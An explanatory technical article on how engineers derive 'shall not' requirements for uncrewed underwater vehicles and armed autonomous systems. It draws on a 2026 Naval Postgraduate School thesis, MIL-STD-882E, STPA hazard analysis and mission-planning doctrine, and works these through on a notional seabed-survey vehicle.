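# How Negative Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles and Weapons Are Derived

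## What negative requirements are and why uncrewed vehicles need them

A requirement is a statement that a finished system has to satisfy, and that its buyer, builder and testers all work from. In engineering documents the word "shall" marks one; NASA, in its guidance on writing requirements, uses "will" for facts instead. Most requirements are positive: they state what a system must do, and how well. A negative requirement, or prohibition, states what a system must not do. For an underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed without a crew, a pair might read:

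- Positive: the vehicle shall map at least 95 percent of the assigned area.
- Negative: the vehicle shall not enter the territorial sea of another state without authorization.

Positive and negative requirements need different evidence. A completed survey is strong evidence that the vehicle can map an area, but no number of completed surveys shows that it will never cross the boundary. A single crossing is enough to show that it can. Neither kind of requirement is much use alone, since a vehicle that never leaves the pier stays out of every forbidden area but maps nothing.

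Negative requirements, which state what a system must not do, are older than autonomous vehicles. An elevator, for instance, must not move with its doors open. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) apply them to vehicles that choose their own actions during a mission. Their positive requirements cover performance, such as probability of detection or navigation precision, while their negative requirements forbid certain types of target or certain maneuvers near sensitive infrastructure. On a crewed vessel, the people aboard would impose many of these limits themselves.

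### Why the limits have to exist before departure

On a crewed ship or a remotely piloted aircraft, a person watches conditions and adjusts the system as they change. An autonomous system has to do both itself. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), this moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid risk, and the builders of an autonomous system have to put that experience into its design.

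Much of the experience has never been written down. The Department of Defense points out that a concept of operations, the document that describes how a force means to use a system, traditionally leaves many assumptions unstated because human readers will infer them. A captain who sees a telecommunications cable on the chart will not anchor on it, even without an order, but an autonomous vehicle might unless someone has written down the limit in a form its software can apply.

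The operator also has little chance to correct an omission once the vehicle is under water. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so a vehicle at depth has no satellite link. Sound travels much farther, but acoustic messages carry little data, get through only intermittently, and are open to interference by an adversary. Fasano and Silva conclude that confidence in such a vehicle has to come from work done before the mission, because nobody can supervise its decisions one by one.

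The usual fallback on other vehicles is to hand control back to a person, which has a poor record even when a person is available. *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) reports on a Naval Postgraduate School project that reviewed autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars. A major cause was that the human did not understand the situation when the autopilot handed back control. The project's remedies were earlier warnings and regular emergency practice for the supervising human, but neither helps much when a vehicle is out of contact. Such a vehicle needs a safe state, a condition it can fall back to by itself, such as surfacing or returning, and somebody has to decide beforehand what will trigger it.

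### What learned software adds

Even a vehicle running entirely on hand-written rules would need negative requirements. Learned software increases that need because its developers do not write out its behavior. They choose a type of model and train it on data, and the patterns it uses depend on that data. In an example from the Department of Defense, a road vehicle's vision software might stop the car whenever it detects a certain shade of red, even without a stop sign. No programmer wrote that rule, so a reviewer reading the code would not find it.

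Testers also cannot try every situation. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, adversary actions, the presence of friendly forces and other variables could easily number in the billions to trillions. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the specification. Traditional software safety compares a program with a description of how it should behave in particular situations. For AI, that description is often implicit, or developers infer it from examples, and no practical set of examples covers every event in the physical world.

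Some learned software also changes after testing. Developers retrain it between missions, and a few designs keep learning during them, so a test result describes only the version that was tested. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) also warns that generative and agentic AI can behave differently from run to run in ways that nobody controls. For weapons, it recommends rigorous governance and testing but not an outright ban.

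A well-chosen prohibition avoids part of this problem. "Shall not enter this area" concerns the vehicle's position, regardless of whether a neural network or a human navigator planned the route. Engineers have to detect when the vehicle approaches the area's boundary, but they do not have to foresee every route the software might propose. The boundary also stays the same when developers retrain the software, so Fasano and Silva want every new version checked against the same prohibitions.

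Writing "shall not" does not automatically bring this benefit, though. The Department of Defense describes a team of engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with the instruction to grasp the tool. Forbidding contact only with listed objects removes the conflict, but the list cannot include everything that might turn up in the workspace, just as no list can include every situation. A prohibition avoids this problem only when it is stated in terms of something general that the vehicle can measure, such as its position, its distance from an obstacle or the error in a sensor reading.

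### The 2026 thesis and its limits

Michael Fasano is a US Navy commander with a background in submarine electronics, and Kevin Silva is a civilian engineer who has worked on the Navy's Virginia-class submarines. They mainly ask how program management and systems engineering can together manage AI-based mission autonomy within the US military's process for buying systems. Mission autonomy here means the ability to plan and carry out mission actions without continuous human control. They also ask how programs should define, break down and trace both kinds of requirement.

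In a qualitative study, Fasano and Silva reviewed government reports, technical standards, journal articles and earlier theses, and compared published accounts of uncrewed vehicle programs. According to a poster for the thesis, also titled *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2026), they coded this material under five headings, including autonomy requirements. They found that safety analyses and policy documents often imply prohibitions, but programs rarely record them as formal requirements.

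They propose adding each prohibition to the requirements baseline, the approved list that only a formal decision can change. Each prohibition would also have traceability, a recorded link back to the danger or rule it comes from and forward to its test. Separate governance software on board would then enforce the prohibitions.

On where the prohibitions come from, Fasano and Silva are brief. They name hazard analysis, mission analysis, legal review and ethical assessment, and then add three kinds of source document: system safety analyses, cybersecurity threat assessments and rules of engagement, which are the orders that say when, where, against whom and by whose authority a force may attack. Four examples follow:

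- a ban on entering restricted geographic areas;
- constraints on interaction with sensitive infrastructure;
- abort criteria, which are measurable conditions for stopping the task, triggered here by degraded sensors;
- limits on engagement authority, the power to order or permit an attack.

They write that these requirements "encode constraints that would otherwise rely on real-time human judgment". How far written limits can do that is open to dispute. But if they replace the decisions an operator would have made at the time, the list matters because nobody will make the decisions that a missing limit would have covered.

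A lot therefore depends on the derivation, but the thesis covers it in only a few sentences. It contains no procedure for getting from a hazard analysis or a legal opinion to a particular prohibition, no worked example with a number in it, and no rule for what to do when two sources conflict. Fasano and Silva apply their framework to a representative underwater program, but only as a narrative. They did not build or test anything, used only unclassified material, and say that any conclusion about reduced risk is inferential. The poster leaves measuring whether negative requirements work to future research.

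Their definition is also stricter than their examples. They define a negative requirement as one that holds under any conditions, but one of their examples forbids entry to certain regions only "without authorization", and an abort criterion has no effect until a sensor has degraded. Most usable prohibitions probably have such a condition. A sensible reading is that no mission goal may override the limit while its condition holds.

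Neither of the two works that the thesis cites for its list of sources supplies the missing procedure. Berzins identifies hazards and research questions, and concludes that several of the hazards had no effective mitigation as of 2021. One of the open questions affects limits fixed in advance. Standard risk analysis combines the severity of an unwanted event with its probability, and assumes that the probability stays constant. That assumption fails for a navy because hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace. Prohibitions that were suitable at departure may therefore be less suitable by the end of a long mission.

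The other citation is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), it requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The policy identifies which bodies of rules apply but doesn't specify how to turn them into limits for one vehicle. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Engineers will need to check prohibitions they trace to the 2023 text against later versions.

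### A notional vehicle

In their thesis, Fasano and Silva describe a medium to large vehicle that leaves from a pier, stays out for long periods and gathers intelligence in contested waters. It maps the seabed, listens passively and places or monitors sensors, with limited or intermittent communications. They give no figures for it. The version below keeps the mapping and passive listening, and all its numbers and places are notional.

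- **Speed and endurance:** 3 knots, or about 1.5 meters per second, for up to 30 days.
- **Mission sensors:** a mapping sonar, and an array of hydrophones (underwater microphones) for passive listening.
- **Navigation sensors:** an inertial system that estimates position from the vehicle's own motion, a Doppler log that measures speed over the seabed, a depth sensor, a forward-looking sonar for obstacles, and a satellite receiver that works only at the surface.
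- **Communications:** a short satellite exchange when the vehicle surfaces, normally every 12 hours. Acoustic messages may get through in between, but nobody can count on them.
- **Operating area:** a rectangle of international waters measuring 30 nautical miles from west to east and 20 from north to south, with depths of 150 to 300 meters.
- **Cable:** a working telecommunications cable that crosses the western half of the area from north to south.
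- **Foreign territorial sea:** its outer limit runs 6 nautical miles east of the area's eastern edge.

The vehicle can cover 36 nautical miles in the 12 hours between contacts. If it surfaced at the eastern edge, reported in and then steered east because of a software fault, it would reach the foreign limit after two hours. Its operators would not expect to hear from it for another ten hours, so an order to turn back would come far too late.

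All four examples from the thesis have a counterpart here. The restricted area is the foreign territorial sea, and the sensitive infrastructure is the cable. An abort criterion might cover failure of the Doppler log. Without the log, the vehicle's position estimate gets steadily worse, and at some point the vehicle should stop mapping and go to a safe state. The vehicle carries no weapon, so limits on engagement authority matter only for an armed variant.

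Engineers find these limits in different ways, depending on the source. In hazard analysis, they start from a loss, such as a severed cable, and discover which actions could cause it. With rules of engagement, someone in authority has already made the decision, and engineers translate it without changing it. Legal review is also mostly translation, while mission analysis and threat assessment involve both discovery and translation.

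Ethical assessment, the remaining item on the thesis's list, is harder to use directly. The Department of Defense concedes that there are no established standards for implementing or testing its five ethical principles for AI in autonomous systems. An ethical concern therefore usually has to become a legal limit, an order or a defined hazard before anyone can test a vehicle against it. That leaves five usable sources.

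| Source of prohibitions | Question it answers | Kind of limit it yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | Which commands, or missing commands, could lead to a loss? | Actions forbidden in a stated context, and abort criteria |
| Mission analysis | What do the task and the orders from above leave the vehicle free to do? | Limits on place, time and task |
| Legal review | Which weapons, or ways of using them, would be unlawful? | Limits on use |
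| Rules of engagement | Who may permit force, against whom, when and where? | Limits on engagement authority |
| Cybersecurity threat assessment | Which data or commands could an attacker falsify or block? | Limits on what the vehicle may trust |

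## How hazard analysis turns a possible loss into a forbidden action

US military programs carry out hazard analysis under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which sets out how to rate a danger and which remedies to prefer but has no procedure for wording a prohibition. Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for that, because its final step produces "shall" and "shall not" statements.

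Edition E is old but still in use. Its first change came out on September 27, 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalog entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) links that change to a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. It also reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F was only one of several options. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local supplement, dated May 1, to Air Force safety rules, still cites edition E with the 2023 change.

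### How the standard rates a danger

The standard rates each possible accident, which it terms a mishap, by severity and probability. Severity depends on deaths, injuries, environmental damage and cost. Probability runs from Frequent, meaning likely to happen often in the life of an item, down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Together they give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic (a death, or $10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
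| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

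Suppose repairing the hypothetical cable would cost $3 million, which makes the damage Critical. If engineers expect the damage to happen at some point in the vehicle's life (Occasional), the risk is Serious, and a representative of the users has to agree before anyone may accept it. Making the accident Remote lowers the risk to Medium. If the accident becomes even less likely, the risk stays Medium in the table until someone eliminates the hazard.

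The probability half of the rating is the weaker one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recounts how a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Berzins's objection about peace and war also applies to the matrix. If an adversary's interference with the sensors is the main cause of cable damage, that damage might be Remote in peacetime and Probable in war. The risk would then rise from Medium to High even though the vehicle is the same.

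For software, the standard gives up on probability as a sufficient measure. Programs are usually written for one application, so there is no historical failure rate to use. Engineers instead combine severity with the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware, in five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nothing can reliably detect an error and step in before the mishap.
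2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: another controller has to complete the software's command, and several independent mechanisms guard against each dangerous condition.
4. Influential: the software supplies safety information to an operator, who doesn't need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

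On a crewed ship, an officer who has to confirm each change of course helps keep the navigation software out of category 1. The notional vehicle has no officer to confirm the movements its software plans, so that planning software belongs in category 1 unless something else on board can overrule it.

A program's category determines how much checking it needs. For a Critical mishap, category 1 software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Category 2 software needs all of that except the code analysis. This difference matters for learned software, because engineers can tell little about its behavior from its code. Adding an independent run-time monitor, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions, could move the planning software into category 2. The monitor would probably need the full set of checks, but it can be short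 and hand-written, so engineers can analyze its code. The move would not reduce the checks where someone could die, because Catastrophic mishaps require the full set in both categories.

A program that skips the checks for the most critical software must record the risk as High. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office has started to adapt this kind of assessment to AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the project.

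### Which safeguards still work without an operator

Once a program has rated a hazard, the standard gives an order of preference for dealing with it, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices, which in general interrupt the mishap as it develops.
4. Add warning devices that alert people.
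5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The last two need a person to notice and respond. No one can see a warning light inside an uncrewed submerged vehicle, and an alarm sent to shore might arrive 12 hours late. Technicians can follow a checklist on the pier before departure, but procedures can't correct anything during the dive. Even for crewed systems, the standard advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a mishap would be Critical or Catastrophic.

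People also catch errors that no procedure mentions. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) gives the example of a weapon on its way to a target that is no longer hostile. A human might recognize the change and hold fire, but an uncrewed system without human control might not.

That leaves design and engineered features. Mission planners could leave a strip one nautical mile wide unsurveyed along the notional cable. The strip would take up 20 of the area's 600 square nautical miles, or about 3 percent, so the vehicle could still map the required 95 percent. But it would have to cross the cable to reach the other side, and its position estimate might be wrong. Builders could also make the vehicle slightly buoyant, so that it floats upward if it loses power. Buoyancy doesn't help if the planning software is driving the vehicle down, so that case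 requires a prohibition.

A prohibition's place in the order of preference depends on how it is enforced. "Shall not descend" is part of an engineered feature if a run-time monitor enforces it, but it is a procedure if it appears only in the operating manual, and nobody is on board to follow it. This is a good reason to pair each written limit with governance software, as Fasano and Silva propose.

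In 2021, Berzins found that several hazards specific to AI in weapons have no good remedy at any level. Under the standard, a program facing such a hazard can withhold the dangerous function from the software or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk.

The order of preference still doesn't specify which actions to forbid. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk.

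### From a damaged cable to a forbidden descent

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA on the premise that an accident can happen while every part works as designed. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. The leg sensors that detected touchdown also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not include them. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. A prohibition on shutting down the engines in response to the false signals would have addressed the problem.

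STPA has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate mainly with aircraft brakes. The following analysis applies them to the notional underwater vehicle.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, L-1 is damage to the cable, L-2 is damage to or loss of the vehicle, and L-3 is failure of the survey. Analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Two are enough for this example:

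- H-1: the vehicle comes too close to the seabed or another object (leads to L-1, L-2 and L-3).
- H-2: the vehicle does not collect usable survey data (leads to L-3).

"The height sensor fails" does not belong on this list because it is one possible cause of H-1, and naming it this early would draw attention away from the other causes. "The vehicle is under water" does not belong either, because the vehicle has to be under water to do its job.

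Negating a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H-1, the constraint is that the vehicle must stay at least a minimum distance above the seabed. This example assumes a minimum of 20 meters and a normal survey height of 40 meters. The limit protects the cable even where the chart misplaces it, but it does not yet specify what the software must do.

In the second step, analysts draw the system's control structure, which shows its controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Operators on shore give the vehicle a mission plan and get reports by satellite. On board, the planning software, or planner, sends commands such as "descend" and "climb" to an autopilot, which moves the fins and runs the propeller. Sensors send back depth, height and position readings. Analysts do not assume that the commands in the diagram will arrive or that the readings will be right.

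Each controller also has a process model, its stored estimate of the state of whatever it controls. The planner's process model must include the vehicle's altitude, which is its height above the seabed. This comes from the Doppler log, which bounces sound off the seabed and can use the echoes to calculate distance as well as speed. The depth sensor cannot replace the log because water pressure indicates only how far the vehicle is below the surface.

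**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts next take each command and consider four ways it could create a hazard: someone fails to give it, someone gives it when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. For two of the planner's commands, the result might be:

| Type of error | "Descend" | "Climb" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The planner does not command descent at the start of a survey line (H-2) | The planner does not command a climb when the vehicle is below minimum height (H-1) |
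| Given | The planner commands descent when the vehicle is already at minimum height (H-1) | The planner commands a climb to the surface when a ship is overhead (H-1) |
| Wrong time or order | The planner commands descent before the vehicle has cleared a ridge (H-1) | The planner commands a climb too long after the vehicle drops below minimum height (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | The planner continues the descent past survey height (H-1) | The planner stops the climb before the vehicle regains minimum height (H-1) |

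Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as a provably complete list of the ways a command can go wrong. The list doesn't cover the situations in which a command might go wrong, so analysts have to think of those themselves, including the ridge and the ship.

Every entry specifies the situation in which a command is unsafe, because a command that was always unsafe would be left out of the design. For example, a vehicle has to descend to survey the seabed, so a requirement can't forbid descending altogether.

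The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the planner might command a descent when the vehicle is already at minimum height because the altitude reading is out of date. Suppose the vehicle passes over a hollow in the seabed and the reading rises to 60 meters. On the steep far side, the Doppler log loses its echo and the software keeps the last value. The seabed then rises by 40 meters, which leaves the vehicle at 20 meters. The planner still uses the 60-meter reading, so it commands a 20-meter descent to return to survey height. This takes the vehicle to the bottom, and onto the cable if it is there.

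No part has broken. The log correctly signaled that it had no echo, the software kept the last value as its designers intended, and the planner corrected the height. The forward-looking sonar might detect the slope in time, but Leveson and Thomas would still keep the scenario, because in STPA the analyst considers the worst case, in which the safeguard fails too.

The scenario leads to the prohibition: the planner shall not command descent while the altitude reading is invalid. Each step in the analysis refers to the one before it, which provides the traceability that Fasano and Silva ask for.

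| Link | Content | Traces to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Damage to the seabed cable | |
| Hazard | The vehicle comes too close to the seabed or another object | Loss |
| System constraint | The vehicle shall stay at least 20 meters above the seabed | Hazard |
| Unsafe control action | The planner commands descent when the vehicle is already at minimum height | Hazard |
| Loss scenario | The Doppler log has lost its echo, and the planner uses an old altitude | Unsafe control action |
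| Prohibition | The planner shall not command descent while the altitude reading is invalid | Loss scenario |

The requirement is based on whether an altitude reading is valid, which the vehicle can check, rather than the shorter "shall not damage the cable." The vehicle has no sensor for cable damage and could detect it only after the fact, if at all.

"Invalid" still needs a definition. It should cover missing echoes, readings that are too old, and fresh readings that are wrong, for instance because the sound reflected off something other than the seabed. One check for wrong readings is to add altitude to depth, which should give the depth of the water. If the vehicle is 200 meters down and the log's altitude reading is 140 meters, the seabed would have to be at 340 meters. The operating area is nowhere deeper than 300 meters, so the software should reject that reading. An attacker could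 also falsify readings, and analysts can use the security version of STPA to look for such causes.

### Why the vehicle also needs an abort

Reversing an unsafe action can produce a positive requirement as well as a prohibition. The presentation *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for both, in which a controller "shall provide" a command in one situation and "shall not provide" it in another. If the danger comes from a missing command, the requirement has to be positive. Three of the eight entries for the notional vehicle are positive: the planner shall command descent at the start of a survey line, shall command a climb when the vehicle is too low, and shall do so within a set time. In the handbook's braking example, two of the six constraints are positive.

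A constraint worded as a prohibition can in fact require an action. One of the handbook's other four constraints forbids less than a certain level of braking during landing, which amounts to an instruction to brake hard enough.

A rule that forbids an action can cause an accident if it isn't paired with a requirement to allow the action when it is needed. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, unless sensors showed that it was on the ground. This was sensible because reversing thrust in the air is dangerous. But on a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water and did not spin as the software required. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

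The notional vehicle could have a similar accident while obeying its new prohibition. Suppose it loses its altitude reading at 40 meters and continues at a constant depth. If the seabed rises one meter for every 20 meters traveled, the vehicle loses about 7.5 centimeters of height per second and hits the bottom in just under nine minutes without ever commanding a descent. The error was failing to climb, so the analysis needs another positive requirement: if the altitude reading stays invalid for longer than a set time, the vehicle shall stop the survey and climb to a safe depth. This is an abort criterion for a degraded sensor, like the one on Fasano and Silva's list. Setting the time limit requires a separate calculation.

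The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that every uncrewed system have an abort function, and that a safety-significant failure put the system into a safe state chosen beforehand. It also recommends treating a system as unsafe until it can be verified as safe. For the notional vehicle, this means an unknown altitude counts as too low. The guide recommends that operators be able to abort a mission where that is "appropriate and feasible", but it usually isn't feasible when a vehicle is submerged and out of contact.

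The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the current mode and surroundings, so the same state can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. The notional area is at least 150 meters deep everywhere, so a vehicle at 100 meters clears the seabed by at least 50 meters. It can hold that depth without the Doppler log, because the depth sensor works by pressure. But without the log's speed readings, it can't confirm for long that it is still inside the area. Eventually it has to surface for a satellite fix, after using its hydrophones to listen for ships. In contested waters, surfacing could also reveal it to an adversary, so the shift from peace to war affects the choice of safe state as well as the risk rating.

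Engineers have run into the same issue with aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes a flight-test aircraft controlled by a neural network, with separate software to keep it within safe limits. The analysis lists six hazards under five types of accident. One hazard came from an earlier rule that the recovery maneuver of an automatic ground-avoidance system must not itself harm the pilot or the aircraft. An abort needs its own prohibitions, such as not letting an underwater vehicle surface under a ship.

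### How STPA compares with older methods

Before STPA, engineers mostly looked for failures. A fault tree starts from an accident and branches back through the combinations of events that could cause it. If engineers know the probability of each event, they can calculate the probability of the accident. In failure modes and effects analysis, they instead start with each component and work out what happens if it fails.

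Suppose the Doppler log and the monitor that should catch its errors each fail on one mission in 100. If the failures are independent, a fault tree gives a one in 10,000 chance of both failing on the same mission. But if the monitor gets its altitude from the same log, one failure can disable both, and the chance rises to about one in 100.

Both methods would find a broken log, but they aren't designed to find the scenario over the hollow, where everything worked to specification. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, draws the same distinction between isolated component failures and unsafe interactions among parts that work correctly.

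According to Leveson and Thomas, every evaluation comparing STPA with older methods, including these two, has favored STPA. They write that it found all the causes the others found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a blind study of this type among the method's applications, run by the Electric Power Research Institute on a reactor's coolant injection system. These strong claims come from the method's developers, and the handbook supports them by citing workshop presentations instead of giving figures. It is plausible that STPA finds more causes involving software and interactions, because the older methods were not built to look for them, but the claim that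 it misses nothing they find needs more evidence.

The handbook acknowledges that a control structure usually leaves out physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread between them. This is a reason to keep a failure analysis for the battery compartment and seals of an underwater vehicle packed with batteries. STPA also produces no probabilities, so a program that uses it needs another source for the probability half of the military risk matrix. The program can still rank its prohibitions by the severity of the losses they trace to.

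A few hazards can produce a long list of requirements. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) analyzes UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle used as an example system in research on software that adapts while it runs. The analysis started from three hazards (loss of separation from the terrain, missing data and inaccurate data) and produced 60 loss scenarios and 50 mitigations. A sensor network in the same study had two hazards and needed 48 mitigations, all written as "shall" statements. A real program with more hazards could easily end up with hundreds of requirements, and its engineers would have to decide which to handle first. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites two papers on ranking unsafe control actions.

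A long list can still be incomplete. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build loss scenarios, partly to help new practitioners, who can get stuck at that step, and partly to make gaps easier to find. Gaps are harder to rule out when software learns. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide warns that machines that learn may create new states, and even new modes of operation, that the original analysis did not cover. The ban on descending with an invalid altitude would still hold after retraining, but if the planner had learned a new maneuver, analysts would have to add a row for it to the table of unsafe control actions.

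## How mission analysis yields limits on place, time and task

The hazard analysis above would not keep the notional vehicle out of foreign waters, because the sea is no more dangerous to the vehicle east of the border than west of it. An analyst could add "diplomatic incident" to the list of losses, but only after learning from the people who ordered the mission that they want to avoid one. Military planners establish what those people want through mission analysis.

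JP 5-0, the US military's manual on joint planning, describes mission analysis as the stage at which a commander's staff studies an order from above and works out what the force has to do. The staff sorts the work into three kinds of task:

- **Specified tasks** appear in the order itself.
- **Implied tasks** do not appear in the order, but the force has to do them to carry out the specified ones.
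- **Essential tasks** are the specified or implied tasks without which the mission fails.

Suppose the notional vehicle is ordered to map the seabed in the operating area, record the sounds of passing ships and return within 30 days. The implied tasks include traveling to the area, crossing the cable, surfacing for position fixes and avoiding ships. If only the mapping is essential, the vehicle can return with poor recordings and the mission still succeeds.

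The staff also works from the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. It helps subordinates act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the circumstances. Here, the intent might be to map the seabed without giving the neighboring state grounds for a protest.

### Constraints and restraints

Orders also limit a commander's freedom. JP 5-0 calls these limits operational limitations and divides them into constraints, which are things the force must do, and restraints, which are things it must not do. For example, General Eisenhower was under a constraint in 1944 when he had to liberate Paris instead of going around it, and General MacArthur was under a restraint in the Korean War because he could not strike Chinese targets north of the Yalu River.

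Engineers use "constraint" for almost any limit on a system, including a ban. Fasano and Silva call negative requirements behavioral constraints, and in STPA the vehicle's 20-meter minimum height is a system constraint. Military planners use the word more narrowly, so an engineer who asks them for "the constraints" might receive "report every 12 hours" and "return within 30 days", but not the ban on entering foreign waters.

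### From an order to a limit

Engineers only have to translate a restraint that is already in the order. They have to discover the others. JP 5-0 is written for human staffs, not for engineers who write limits for software. A workable method for them has four steps:

1. List the tasks, including the implied ones.
2. List the outcomes the commander would not accept even if the task succeeded.
3. For each outcome, ask what the vehicle could do to bring it about.
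4. State a limit that rules this out, in terms the vehicle can check.

The words "even if the task succeeded" keep the second list short, because positive requirements already cover failure to do the task. A staff officer could ask the commander: "The vehicle is back and the map is complete. What could have happened on the way that would make you regret sending it?" For the notional mission, the answers might lead to three limits:

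| Unacceptable outcome | What the vehicle could do to cause it | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neighboring state finds the vehicle in its territorial sea | Turn too wide after a survey line, avoid a ship by going east, or drift over the border on the surface | The vehicle shall not enter the territorial sea of another state without authorization |
| The vehicle runs out of power on the way home and someone else recovers it | Stay to fill gaps in the map until it has too little power for the return trip | The vehicle shall not remain in the operating area after day 26 |
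| The vehicle starts a confrontation | Follow a warship, or approach another state's equipment on the seabed | The vehicle shall not begin a task that is not on the mission's approved list |

**Place.** The border has to be a line of coordinates that the software can compare with the vehicle's estimated position. That estimate will be somewhat wrong, so the vehicle has to turn back before it reaches the line, and how far before has to be calculated separately. "Without authorization" also needs a definition, because the vehicle can't judge whether a government has given permission. It could mean that neither a specific entry in the mission plan nor a verified message from the operators permits the crossing.

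The limit must also apply when something goes wrong. If the vehicle surfaces at the area's eastern edge and drifts on a one-knot current, it will cross the border in six hours, possibly before its next scheduled contact. Surfacing and waiting is therefore not a suitable safe state there unless the vehicle can hold its position.

Planners can lower the risk further by changing the route. Suppose the mapping sonar covers a strip 0.4 nautical miles wide. The vehicle can survey the area in 50 lines running west to east or 75 lines running north to south, and either way the lines total 1,500 nautical miles. With west-to-east lines, it would turn at the eastern edge about 25 times and cross the cable 50 times. With north-to-south lines, it would come close to the eastern edge only near the end of the survey and need to cross the cable only once while mapping. The prohibition is still necessary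 because the planning software might change the pattern, or a ship might force the vehicle off its line.

**Time.** If the pier is three days' travel away, a vehicle with 30 days of endurance has to start back by the end of day 27, or day 26 to keep one day in reserve. It arrives at the end of day 3, so it has 23 days in the area. At 3 knots, the survey lines take 500 hours, or about 21 days, which leaves about two days for turns, surfacing and unfavorable currents. The vehicle can check the day-26 limit with its own clock, but strong currents could drain the battery early, so it also needs a limit based on remaining charge.

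**Task.** The planning software might choose to follow a ship, inspect an object on the seabed or use spare days for a second survey, since each could produce useful intelligence. It is safer to allow only the specified and implied tasks than to forbid unwanted tasks by name, because a list of forbidden tasks will be incomplete for the same reason as a list of objects that a robot arm must not touch. If planners forget an implied task, such as avoiding ships, the vehicle will fail to do something it should, and testers are more likely to notice that failure than an unwanted task nobody imagined.

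These limits do not depend on what the vehicle can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's CEO, an operator still had to make the final decision to attack.

### The directive's rule on time and area

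US policy already requires limits of this kind for armed systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and within other relevant environmental and operational limits. If the system can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

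The commander and operator have to choose limits in hours and miles for each mission, because the directive sets no standard ones. Testers have to show that the system will obey the limits. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact can't ask an operator, so in practice it has to end the engagement.

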